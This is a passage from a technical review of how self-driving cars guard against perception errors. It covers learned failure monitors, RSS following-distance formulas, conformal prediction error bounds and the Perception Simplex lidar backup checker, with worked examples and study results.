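The monitor can warn about an object the planner missed, perhaps because the network still responded weakly to it. In this study, a miss meant that no detection with a score of at least 0.2 lay close enough to the object. The object may still have had a lower score, like the pedestrian in the street scene, whose score glare reduced but not to zero. With VAD, the monitor reads the 100 strongest candidate objects, including ones too weak to count as detections. The token for the plan also draws on the planner's internal map, where an object can leave a trace without becoming a detection. UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks, which fits its much lower rates. In one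 simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus straight ahead, and RiskMonitor-T wrongly predicted no crash. A less encouraging explanation is that the monitor has learned which situations tend to be risky, such as turning in dense traffic, and would give the same warning without any trace of the object. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that raises an alarm when the plan comes within 1 meter of any position the planner predicts for other road users. Its alarms were mostly correct, but it missed 39 to 55 percent of collisions. In average precision, a measure that rewards ranking dangerous plans above harmless ones, RiskMonitor-G significantly beat this rule on three of the four planners, and RiskMonitor-T on none. General measures of uncertainty did much worse. For example, disagreement among five retrained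 versions of UniAD about where the car should end up identified collisions only slightly better than chance.

A 10 percent false-alarm rate would be far too high on the road, because at the dataset's two frames a second it produces roughly 660 false flags an hour. When Xiong and colleagues counted each run of consecutive flags as one alarm and allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G warned of 34 to 54 percent of the dangerous episodes. Allowing one every 30 seconds raised this to between 71 and 84 percent. The test scenes contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to test a more tolerable rate such as one false alarm an hour.

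They then used the alarms to trigger the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images of dangerous scenarios. At the first alarm, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² until it stopped, and it stayed stopped. Each column below gives the collision rates in 1,000 runs with UniAD.

| Scenario | No monitor | Hand-written rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
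| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The large reduction shows that the warnings often come early enough to be useful. But every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so braking early was nearly always right. The test therefore can't measure how often the same monitor would stop a car in traffic for no reason.

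### Fast alarms and slow reasoning

Some hazards depend on how the car interprets an object. A truck carrying switched-off traffic lights is an ordinary obstacle, but a car that treats the lights as working signals may do something dangerous. A large language model could recognize the situation from a description, but it might not do so before the car reaches the truck.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the work between a fast model and a slow one. An object detector lists what is in view, and a small language model converts that description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. If the embedding is not similar enough to any stored from ordinary operation, the system raises an alarm. A large language model then decides whether the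 anomaly is harmless and, if not, which of several prepared fallbacks to use. Meanwhile, the planner uses a control method, covered in the section on fallback maneuvers, that allows only movements that keep those fallbacks within reach for the longest time the answer may take. In practice, this usually slows the vehicle down.

On a small onboard computer, the object detector took 0.025 seconds, the small language model 0.028 and a larger embedding model 0.32. Remote models that reasoned step by step took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 for GPT-4. A car at 50 km/h would travel 43 meters while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 262 meters while waiting for GPT-4. These 2024 timings are dated, but any remote model also depends on a network connection.

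The driving part of the system has been tested only on drones. In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 percent, and one that began to plan a fallback only after the alarm succeeded in 15 percent. The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds, half the average time that Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If an answer takes longer than assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers also flew a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. It diverted when another drone was on the box and landed as planned when the only anomaly was an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor.

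For cars, they tested only whether the system recognizes anomalies, using written scenarios and images from the CARLA driving simulator. With an error-free list of the objects in each image, the better embedding model flagged 95 percent of anomalous scenes and 5 percent of normal ones. CLIP, a model that works directly from the image, flagged 86 percent of anomalous scenes and 5 percent of normal ones. But when its stored examples came only from other routes, it flagged 57 percent of normal scenes, because a new street looked unfamiliar even if nothing on it was dangerous.

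The slow model also makes mistakes. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for intervention in 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would therefore have dismissed about one in nine dangerous anomalies that the fast model had correctly flagged.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does much of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal operation, models that work with both images and text occasionally identify places to retreat to and anticipate what might fail. After an alarm, the system only has to compute a path around dangerous areas to one of these places. According to Hodge and colleagues, it accepts a fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state. In the demonstrations, a drone looked for a safe roof and avoided burning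 buildings, and a walking robot kept away from chemical spills. Neither demonstration involved a car, but a car could prepare similarly by keeping track of the last usable stretch of shoulder.

### Temporal rules over learned representations

The temporal rules described earlier need a list of objects to refer to, and an end-to-end system may not produce a reliable one. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules about embeddings instead. An engineer supplies reference images of a concept, such as a robot's gripper with nothing in it, and a pretrained vision network converts them into embeddings z_g. The monitor treats the concept as present at time t if the current image's embedding z_t is close enough to at least one of them:

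min ‖z_t − z_g‖ ≤ ε

Engineers can then combine such conditions using "always", "eventually" and "until". In one example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule fails in the fourth frame, when the robot has grasped the object and the distance exceeds ε. Because the distance rises steadily, such a monitor might be able to warn before a rule fails.

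The threshold ε again trades misses against false alarms. Kapoor and colleagues tested two settings on a simulated robot that steers like a simple car and has to reach a goal. The setting that balanced the two kinds of error detected 83 percent of the moments when the robot was at the goal, and 87 percent of its reports were correct. The other setting, which used conformal prediction to favor catching true events, detected 93 percent, and 79 percent of its reports were correct.

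Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to five recordings of real robot arms, and it got the order of the steps right in four. In the fifth, the network's embeddings for different steps were too similar. The researchers did not test any road vehicles, but a comparable problem could arise on the road. A rule such as "never enter a coned-off lane" would work only if the embeddings distinguished a closed lane from an open one beside a row of cones. Someone would also have to think of each hazard in advance and supply pictures of it.

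### When the monitor is wrong too

Most of these monitors are themselves learned models, so they add another component that can fail. A monitor can still be useful without being perfect. If it misses an error, the car is no worse off than it would have been without the monitor, provided that engineers haven't reduced other protections because they trust it. False alarms do less harm if the car's first response is mild, as with a degraded camera.

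The objection is more serious when the monitor and the planner share a weakness. Xiong and colleagues could attribute about 360 of UniAD's collisions to either a detected or an undetected object, and 40 of these, or 11 percent, involved an undetected one. At the 10 percent false-alarm rate, RiskMonitor-G would catch about 259 of the 360. That would reduce the total substantially, but the share involving undetected objects would rise to about a third, or 33 of the remaining 101.

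As with the earlier learned failure predictors, a change in surroundings can affect both models at once. The tokens that RiskMonitor uses differ markedly between recorded drives, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform worse on drives unlike those in its training data. CLIP has a similar problem with false alarms on new routes. A hand-written rule doesn't solve this problem, because it still relies on the objects and paths that the planner's learned components output.

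Developers need many dangerous errors to measure how well a monitor works. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 percent of them, it would have to catch every error in a random sample of about 300. The UniAD test had 40 dangerous errors involving undetected objects, and RiskMonitor-G missed 33 of them. Another network reading the same tokens would probably help little, but a radar that detects the bus would add information the planner never had. This is the argument for the separate backup channels discussed later.

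## Safety margins in distance and speed

A safety margin, such as the 4.3 spare meters in the stopping example, works even if a perception error goes undetected, whereas a monitor protects the car only when it raises an alarm. To choose a margin, engineers need to know how much room a maneuver takes in the worst case and how large the perception errors can get.

### How far to stay behind another car

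Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel proposed in 2017. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each rule as a condition the car can check now, paired with a response that keeps the car safe from then on if the condition holds. When one car follows another, the condition is a minimum gap and the response is to brake.

The gap has to be large enough for a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and happens to be accelerating during that moment, and then it brakes less hard than the front car. The rule uses these symbols:

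- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time
- b_r is the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve once it responds
- b_f is the hardest braking the front car is capable of

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and speeds up to v_r + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r). The front car also travels some distance before it stops, v_f²/(2b_f), and the rear car can use that room. The minimum gap is therefore

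d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the response takes 0.5 seconds. The rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 meters. At this speed, that is 1.7 seconds of driving, slightly less than the two-second rule.

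The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Hasuo proves that this is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. If the two braking values in the example are swapped, the formula gives a gap of zero. But by the end of the response time the front car has slowed to 13 m/s and the rear car has reached 16 m/s, so the rear car gains 1.9 meters in all before the speeds match. If the initial gap were smaller than that, the cars would touch while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula for these cases.

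RSS also treats the distance and the speeds as known. Suppose perception can overestimate the distance to the front car by 1 meter and its speed by 1 m/s. The front car may then be driving at only 14 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance from 14.1 to 12.3 meters. Adding 1 meter for the distance error raises the required gap to 28.5 meters. Errors in the other direction do no harm here, since they only make the car more careful.

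Late detection increases the required gap far more than plausible errors in position and speed do, so a margin that covers those errors can still be much too small. If the detector takes an extra 0.6 seconds to detect that the front car is braking, the response time rises from 0.5 to 1.1 seconds and the required gap from 25.7 to 40.6 meters. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout the response time.

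### Sets of possible worlds

In *PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware RSS, 2020), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed making the RSS rules account for such errors. Perception gives the planner a set of possible descriptions of the surroundings, rather than the usual single one, and the set contains the true description with a chosen probability. The car may take an action only if it is safe under every description in the set.

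In one example, perception estimates the front car's speed at 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The speed lies between 29 and 31 m/s at 68 percent confidence, and between 28 and 32 m/s at 95 percent. The planner has to assume the lowest speed in the range. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², this increases the required gap by about 4 meters at 68 percent confidence and 7 meters at 95 percent. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the planner would have to assume a speed six standard deviations below the estimate, or 24 m/s, which adds 20 meters to the gap. The 20-meter figure holds only if the errors still follow a bell curve that far from its center, where there are hardly any data to check it.

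The same idea applies to object classes. If perception can't tell whether the object ahead is a moving car or a fixed obstacle, the set contains both, so the planner can't assume the object will keep moving forward while braking. In the example at 15 m/s, this raises the required gap from 25.7 to 39.8 meters.

The method requires the perception system to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of this uncertainty. Some of them, such as labeling mistakes in the training images, can't be detected from a network's output while the car is driving. If the set is too narrow for this reason, the planner underestimates the uncertainty.

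Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* gives sample requirements that show how accurate and reliable perception must be under PURSS. The system would have to detect whether something blocks the lane and measure its distance to within 5 centimeters, at a risk level of one in a billion and at all times within the operational design domain. Telling a vehicle from a fixed obstacle would need a risk level of only one in 10,000, for 90 percent of the time. Czarnecki concluded that nobody could yet assure learned perception to the level that collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in reducing risk at an earlier stage. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, also object that the PURSS proposal did not work out a software design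 or examine the effect on driving performance.

### Acting on the riskiest state

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) learn the set of possible worlds from recorded perception errors. They start from a "perception contract", M, which lists the outputs perception may produce in each true situation x. For example, if the car ahead is 20 meters away, the contract might allow any reading from 18 to 25 meters.

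While driving, the car has only the reading y, so it applies the contract in reverse to find M⁻¹(y), the set of all situations that could have produced y. For example, a reading of 24 meters might be compatible with true distances from 19 to 27 meters. The car then picks the riskiest situation in the set, in this case 19 meters, and drives as if perception had reported that distance.

Miao and colleagues prove a theorem about this rule. Let R be a set of safe situations, from each of which some control action keeps the car inside R. A car that starts in R never leaves it, provided that

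- in every situation in R and every kind of weather considered, perception's output is one that the contract allows (they call this conformance)
- the controller would keep the car in R if perception were perfect
- any action that keeps the car in R from a riskier situation also does so from a less risky one

The last assumption is reasonable for following distance, because braking hard enough for a car 19 meters ahead is also enough for one 27 meters ahead. It is less reasonable for steering. Suppose the self-driving car may be 80 centimeters left of the lane's center or 40 centimeters right of it. The left position is riskier, so the car steers right. If it was already right of center, this moves it closer to the right lane line.

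Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With learned perception, only the nine in clear weather did, and the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in the 45 with rain and fog. With the correction, 33 of those 45 ended safely. The added caution made the corrected runs take 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

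In the other 12 scenarios, perception produced outputs that the learned contract didn't allow. On test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2 percent of the time, but the theorem requires it to do so every time. At ten frames a second, the remaining 8.8 percent would be about 53 frames a minute. The theorem's safety guarantee depends entirely on perception meeting the contract, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that no method of learning a contract from data can guarantee complete conformance.

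### An error bound from data

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a bound and control how often it fails, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. For example, engineers could use it to set a bound on a detector's distance error that holds at least 80 percent of the time.

1. They run the detector on frames it did not train on and for which they know the true distances. This small calibration set has nine frames.
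2. They sort the nine errors by size: 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.6 meters.
3. They calculate the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of frames and α the share of failures they accept. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, k is 8.
4. They use the eighth error, 1.4 meters, as the bound. On the road, the planner assumes that each detected object is within 1.4 meters of its reported position.

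This works because, if the next frame comes from the same source as the nine calibration frames, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, it is no larger than the eighth calibration error. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the ten frames would not change the probabilities.

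For a 90 percent bound, the rank is 9 and the bound is 2.6 meters. For a 95 percent bound, the rank is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the bound is infinite. A bound with a failure rate of one in a billion, the figure in Czarnecki's requirements, would take almost a billion independent calibration frames.

Yang, Lee and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, show how the bound enters a planner. The planner may choose a position x only if

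‖x − ŷ‖ − r ≥ ε

where ŷ is the obstacle's predicted position, r the clearance the car should keep and ε the conformal bound. With a clearance of 1 meter and a bound of 1.4, the planner stays 2.4 meters away from the predicted position. If the prediction is off by no more than 1.4 meters, the true distance is at least 1 meter. In effect, the planner enlarges each obstacle by the size of the bound.

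A moving obstacle needs a separate bound for each future moment, because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. To keep the total failure rate at 5 percent over 20 time steps, Yang and colleagues allow 0.25 percent per step, which requires at least 399 recorded trajectories. They also assume that obstacles don't react to the vehicle. This is doubtful in traffic, where a pedestrian who sees a car coming may wait or hurry.

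In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) measured the benefit of enlarging obstacles for a simulated robot with a noisy depth sensor. The robot fits an ellipse around each obstacle. Using conformal prediction with 5,000 calibration samples and a target of 95 percent, the researchers obtained a scaling factor of 1.346. Each axis of an ellipse is multiplied by the square root of this factor, which lengthens it by 16 percent, so an obstacle 2 meters wide counts as 2.3 meters wide. The enlargement reduced the share of trials in which the robot failed to reach its goal safely from 9.3 to 3.9 percent. The simulation drew its sensor noise from one fixed distribution, and conformal prediction should work best under that condition.

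Using one fixed bound for every object is wasteful, because it adds as much margin around a nearby car in plain view as around a distant, half-hidden one. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, divide each error by the detector's uncertainty estimate before ranking the errors to set the bound. On the road, they multiply the bound by the detector's uncertainty estimate for each object, so harder objects get wider margins. On three driving datasets, this reduced a penalty score for wide or wrong intervals by up to 39 percent, with no loss of coverage.

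### What the guarantee averages over

Conformal prediction guarantees that the bound holds in a given share of all cases taken together, but not in that share of each kind of case. If 80 percent of driving is by day and 20 percent at night, a 90 percent bound may hold 99 percent of the time by day and only 54 percent at night. The guarantee also allows failures to cluster. As with missed detections, consecutive frames tend to share their errors, so a bound may fail for a whole minute while the car follows one strangely shaped truck.

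The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the bound from any one set may hold more or less often than the target. With the nine frames above, there is a 7 percent chance of drawing a set whose "80 percent" bound holds less than 60 percent of the time. With 5,000 samples and a 95 percent target, the rate at which the bound holds will nearly always be within about one percentage point of the target.

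A change of conditions is worse because it breaks exchangeability itself. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used a conformal method to set a detector's confidence threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20 percent of the objects in an image on average. With the threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a planner could hardly drive.

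The results in bad weather by day were better. On a set of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, using a separate threshold for each condition kept misses just under 20 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, while a single threshold missed 25.1 percent in fog. But the car would have to know which threshold applies, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog. Their detector was trained on everyday photographs, not driving scenes specifically, so a production system should do better on both counts. Still, allowing a detector to miss one object in five is a very loose limit for a car.

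A shift can also make the bound too wide. In a test on nuScenes, *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated a 90 percent bound on forecasts for slow traffic and applied it to vehicles faster than 5 m/s. The bound held 99.8 percent of the time, probably because fast vehicles mostly drive straight. The paper treats this as a sign of robustness, but the result depended on the direction of the shift. A bound calibrated on predictable highway traffic would probably be too narrow in town.

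### Objects that perception never reports

All these margins apply only to objects that perception has detected. If glare hides a pedestrian completely, the system has no bounding box to enlarge, so the planner leaves no margin around her.

Many published guarantees also ignore objects that the detector misses. Taylor and colleagues reviewed conformal methods for object detection and found that several measure coverage only for detected objects, so a missed pedestrian doesn't count as a failure. Their own method counts misses as failures and lowers the confidence threshold until the detector finds enough objects. But some objects get no box at any threshold, and in that case no threshold can meet a strict limit on misses.

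The method in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) instead enlarges all the boxes in an environment during calibration until together they enclose every real object, as seen from every position the robot might occupy. A missed object therefore counts as an error, but only neighboring boxes can cover it. If the nearest detected object is 5 meters away from a missed pedestrian, that object's box has to grow by about 5 meters, and every other box grows by the same amount. The method can't cover a missed object if the perception system detects nothing, because there are no boxes to enlarge.

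The remedy is for the planner to treat space as possibly occupied until the sensors show that it is empty. A lidar pulse that reaches the road 30 meters ahead is evidence that nothing stood in its path, but a white patch in a camera image is not evidence of an empty road, even if the detector reports no objects there. Hasuo lists caution in areas with limited visibility among the informal principles behind RSS, and that caution calls for this kind of reasoning.

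The car must then be able to stop within the distance s that it can confirm to be clear. With response time ρ and braking b, the highest safe speed is

v = b·(√(ρ² + 2s/b) − ρ)

The table gives this speed for a response time of 0.5 seconds. The braking values for snow and ice correspond to friction coefficients of 0.41 and 0.14, the values Groß and colleagues use.

| Confirmed clear distance | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Snow (4 m/s²) | Ice (1.4 m/s²) |
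|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 26 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 39 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 40 m | 74 km/h | 58 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 80 m | 109 km/h | 84 km/h | 51 km/h |

In fog, s should be the distance at which the system reliably detects a pedestrian, which may be much shorter than the distance at which it can detect a truck. Perception Simplex (see the section on backup channels) derives this kind of speed limit from a lidar algorithm that engineers can verify.

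The limit protects against things already standing in the road, but not against a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Suppose she appears 1 meter to the side of the car's path and runs at 3 m/s, reaching it in a third of a second. A car doing 50 km/h on a dry road can't stop in time if she appears between about 5 and 21 meters ahead, a stretch of 16 meters. The stretch shrinks to 6 meters at 30 km/h and 3 meters at 20 km/h. It never quite disappears, because she reaches the car's path before the car can respond.

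More room to the side also helps. If the car passes the van with 2 meters to spare instead of 1, the dangerous stretch at 30 km/h is less than 4 meters long, and below about 8 km/h it disappears. But no practical speed would be safe if there were a child behind every parked car. Koopman and colleagues write that a car that always assumed there was one would cause permanent gridlock.

One proposal is for the car to adjust its assumption about whether a child might run into the street to the situation, as human drivers do. In the middle of the night, the car would consider a running child unlikely. It would raise its estimate if children were nearby. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would expect a child to follow and would slow to a crawl. This is sensible, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate of probability, and the car has to recognize the ball.

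### What large margins cost

The RSS formula is only as reliable as the braking values engineers put into it, and these vary widely. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The table shows their results for a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) on a good road. The last column adds how many cars per hour could pass in one lane if each were 5 meters long and kept exactly this gap.

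| Rear car's braking | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 41 m | 1,980 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 52 m | 1,570 |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100 m | 860 |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338 m | 260 |
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 695 m | 130 |

A car that always prepared for ice would need about 17 times the gap it needs on a dry road. Other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. Even this margin can fail, as in an icy valley Koopman and colleagues describe, where the front car slides up the far slope and then backward into the car behind it. They also reject the compromise of treating a merely rare case as the "worst case", because this hides the remaining risk without removing it.

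They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs. Each has its own limits on friction, slope and other conditions, and its own gap, which engineers can prove safe within those limits. On flat, dry pavement the car would use 41 meters. Near freezing, before a bridge, it would switch to a micro-ODD that allows for ice, even if it hadn't detected any. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove the uncertainty, which now lies in whether the car has selected the right micro-ODD. A car that fails to recognize ice will keep a gap of 41 meters when it needs 695.

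Groß and colleagues instead estimate the friction under the front car while driving, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and choose a value that has at most a one in 100,000 or one in a million chance of being too low. In their simulation of trucks driving in a platoon, this reduced the average required gap from 14.7 to 10.4 meters with a response time of 0.1 seconds, and from 33.4 to 29.0 meters with 0.8 seconds. They assumed bell-shaped errors of known width, and the benefit could vanish with less accurate friction estimates.

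The gaps in the table are so long mainly because of the rear car's poor grip, not the friction under the front car. When the rear car is on ice, Koopman and colleagues' figures range only from 621 meters behind a car that can hardly brake to 727 meters behind one that stops almost instantly. The simulation by Groß and colleagues treats the rear car's grip as known. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes from time to time, but a test on dry pavement is little help in predicting the grip on ice around the next bend.

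*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to keep the probability of too small a safety margin below a threshold. This lets developers trade safety against performance explicitly. Someone still has to choose and justify the threshold, and the calculated probability can be no more accurate than the model of perception errors behind it.

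How much caution is acceptable also depends on how people drive. Czarnecki notes that RSS makes automated cars more conservative than human drivers, for example when negotiating a merge. At city speeds the difference need not be large. In the example at 15 m/s, the 2.8 meters added for perception errors would cut a lane's capacity by about 8 percent if every car kept the larger gap. Koopman and colleagues would let a new system start below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions. At those speeds it can stop quickly, and collisions with pedestrians are less often fatal. They would raise the speed only in conditions for which engineers have validated a smaller margin.

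## Backup perception channels and independent checkers

When the main detector misses a pedestrian, another part of the car has to detect her. This could be a second detector with its own sensor, or a much simpler program that only checks whether the road ahead is clear. The usefulness of either backup depends mostly on how often it fails at the same time as the main detector and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

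### The Simplex pattern

In the 1990s Lui Sha and other engineers developed the Simplex architecture for control software. A capable controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time, and a second controller that is simple enough to verify serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the machine enters a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the decision module, so they can retrain or replace the capable controller without repeating the verification.

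In a car, the decision module also has to know where the obstacles are. If it relies on the same neural network as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the decision module its own perception system in *Perception Simplex*.

The ordinary driving software is called the mission layer, and in the tests it is Baidu's Apollo. A separate safety layer finds obstacles in the lidar data with a geometric algorithm and compares them with the mission layer's list of objects. For each obstacle missing from that list, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car could stop. If they could, it brakes. It can't steer, and it releases the brakes once the mission layer reports the obstacle too.

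### Why the checker can ignore object classes

The car has to reach its destination without entering any of the regions O₁ to O_M that obstacles occupy. Staying out of each region is the same as staying out of all of them combined, so the car's position x has to satisfy

x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

The checker therefore doesn't need to know what an obstacle is, or even where one ends and the next begins.

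The checker can also ignore an obstacle's height, except to decide whether the car fits underneath, as with an overhead sign. It can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another one for now, because the car would hit the nearer one first. As with following distances, only overestimates of distance need a strict limit, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 centimeters plus 5 percent of the distance. For each obstacle, the checker needs its distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

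The mission layer still uses object classes to predict how objects will move. The checker ignores classes, so it can't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block and will brake for both.

### From beam spacing to a speed limit

The safety layer uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a column of lasers, each aimed slightly higher than the one below it. The algorithm goes up the column, calculating the slope of the line between the points where neighboring lasers hit. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. Where it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the upper point and all points above it as an obstacle.

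For example, suppose a lidar is 2.2 meters above the road and its beams are about 0.3 degrees apart. One beam hits the road 20 meters ahead, and a box stands half a meter beyond that point. The next beam hits the box 6 centimeters above the road. The line between the two points rises at only 7 degrees, so the algorithm still treats the upper point as road. The third beam reaches the box's position at a height of 17 centimeters. If the box is 20 centimeters tall, this beam hits it too, and the algorithm marks an obstacle because the line between the two points on the box is vertical. The algorithm would miss a box 15 centimeters tall because the third beam would pass over it.

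The beams spread apart with distance, so the minimum height grows. Bansal and colleagues derived it for each distance and drew a straight line above the resulting jagged curve. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar's beam angles and mounting height. Engineers can choose the lowest obstacle that the car must detect and solve for the greatest distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a small reserve gives the available stopping distance, and the formula from the previous section turns that distance into the highest safe speed.

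With a simulated 32-beam lidar, a car can travel at up to 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) and still be certain to detect an obstacle 0.75 meters tall (the back of a sedan) in time to stop. This assumes braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The lidar has a range of 100 meters, but it is certain to detect this obstacle only within about 21 meters.

The assumed delay is too short, because the safety layer's worst-case computing times add up to 0.048 seconds and brakes need time to build up pressure. With a total delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit falls to 52 km/h. A denser lidar raises the limit. For the 64-beam sensor on Waymo's cars, the minimum height stays below half a meter out to 75 meters, which would allow about 108 km/h with the same delay. But a person lying on the road is lower than half a meter, so the car might have to be much closer before detection is certain.

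### Injected faults and recorded obstacles

To test the safety layer, Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle and deleted that vehicle from the list Apollo passed on. The car started 10 to 100 meters away at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. They compared these runs with Apollo driving normally and with a car that braked immediately, which is the best any checker could do. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

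At starting speeds below the limit, the car with the fault had the same outcomes as one that braked immediately. Those outcomes can include collisions, because a car that starts at 15 m/s only 10 meters from an obstacle can't stop in time even with immediate braking. Above the limit, the car with the fault crashed more often than the one that braked immediately, though it sometimes still stopped in time.

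Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 98,224 labeled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the algorithm to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automated comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had found but split into pieces, which left no misses.

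That is a good result for such a simple algorithm, but the count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The scenes last about 20 seconds each, so the same obstacles appear in many frames, and the system's designers judged the doubtful cases themselves. The count also covered only missed obstacles, not false detections of obstacles that weren't there.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away and at least as tall as the chosen minimum. It also requires that

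- every beam that hits a solid surface returns a strong enough signal, which may not happen in fog, dust or rain, or on very dark, reflective or transparent surfaces
- the obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam (just under 18 centimeters at 75 meters)
- at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle, which rules out the first 7 meters or so unless the car has extra sensors mounted lower
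- the brakes work as well as assumed, and data arrive on time

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and a filter could in principle remove a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb cuts the lidar's range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. This is probably far too pessimistic, because they attribute the clear-weather range limit entirely to losses in the air, which are only about 1 percent at 100 meters by the coefficient they use. The car still needs some estimate of its current range, because otherwise its speed limit will be wrong in bad weather, when the limit matters most.

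Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among four fatal crashes that motivated their design, but a checker that brakes only for obstacles the main system missed would probably have done nothing there. Uber's system had detected the woman but failed to predict her path. The other three crashes involved Teslas that failed to detect two trucks and a highway barrier. A lidar checker might well have helped in those crashes, but the cars had no lidar.

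### Voting among channels

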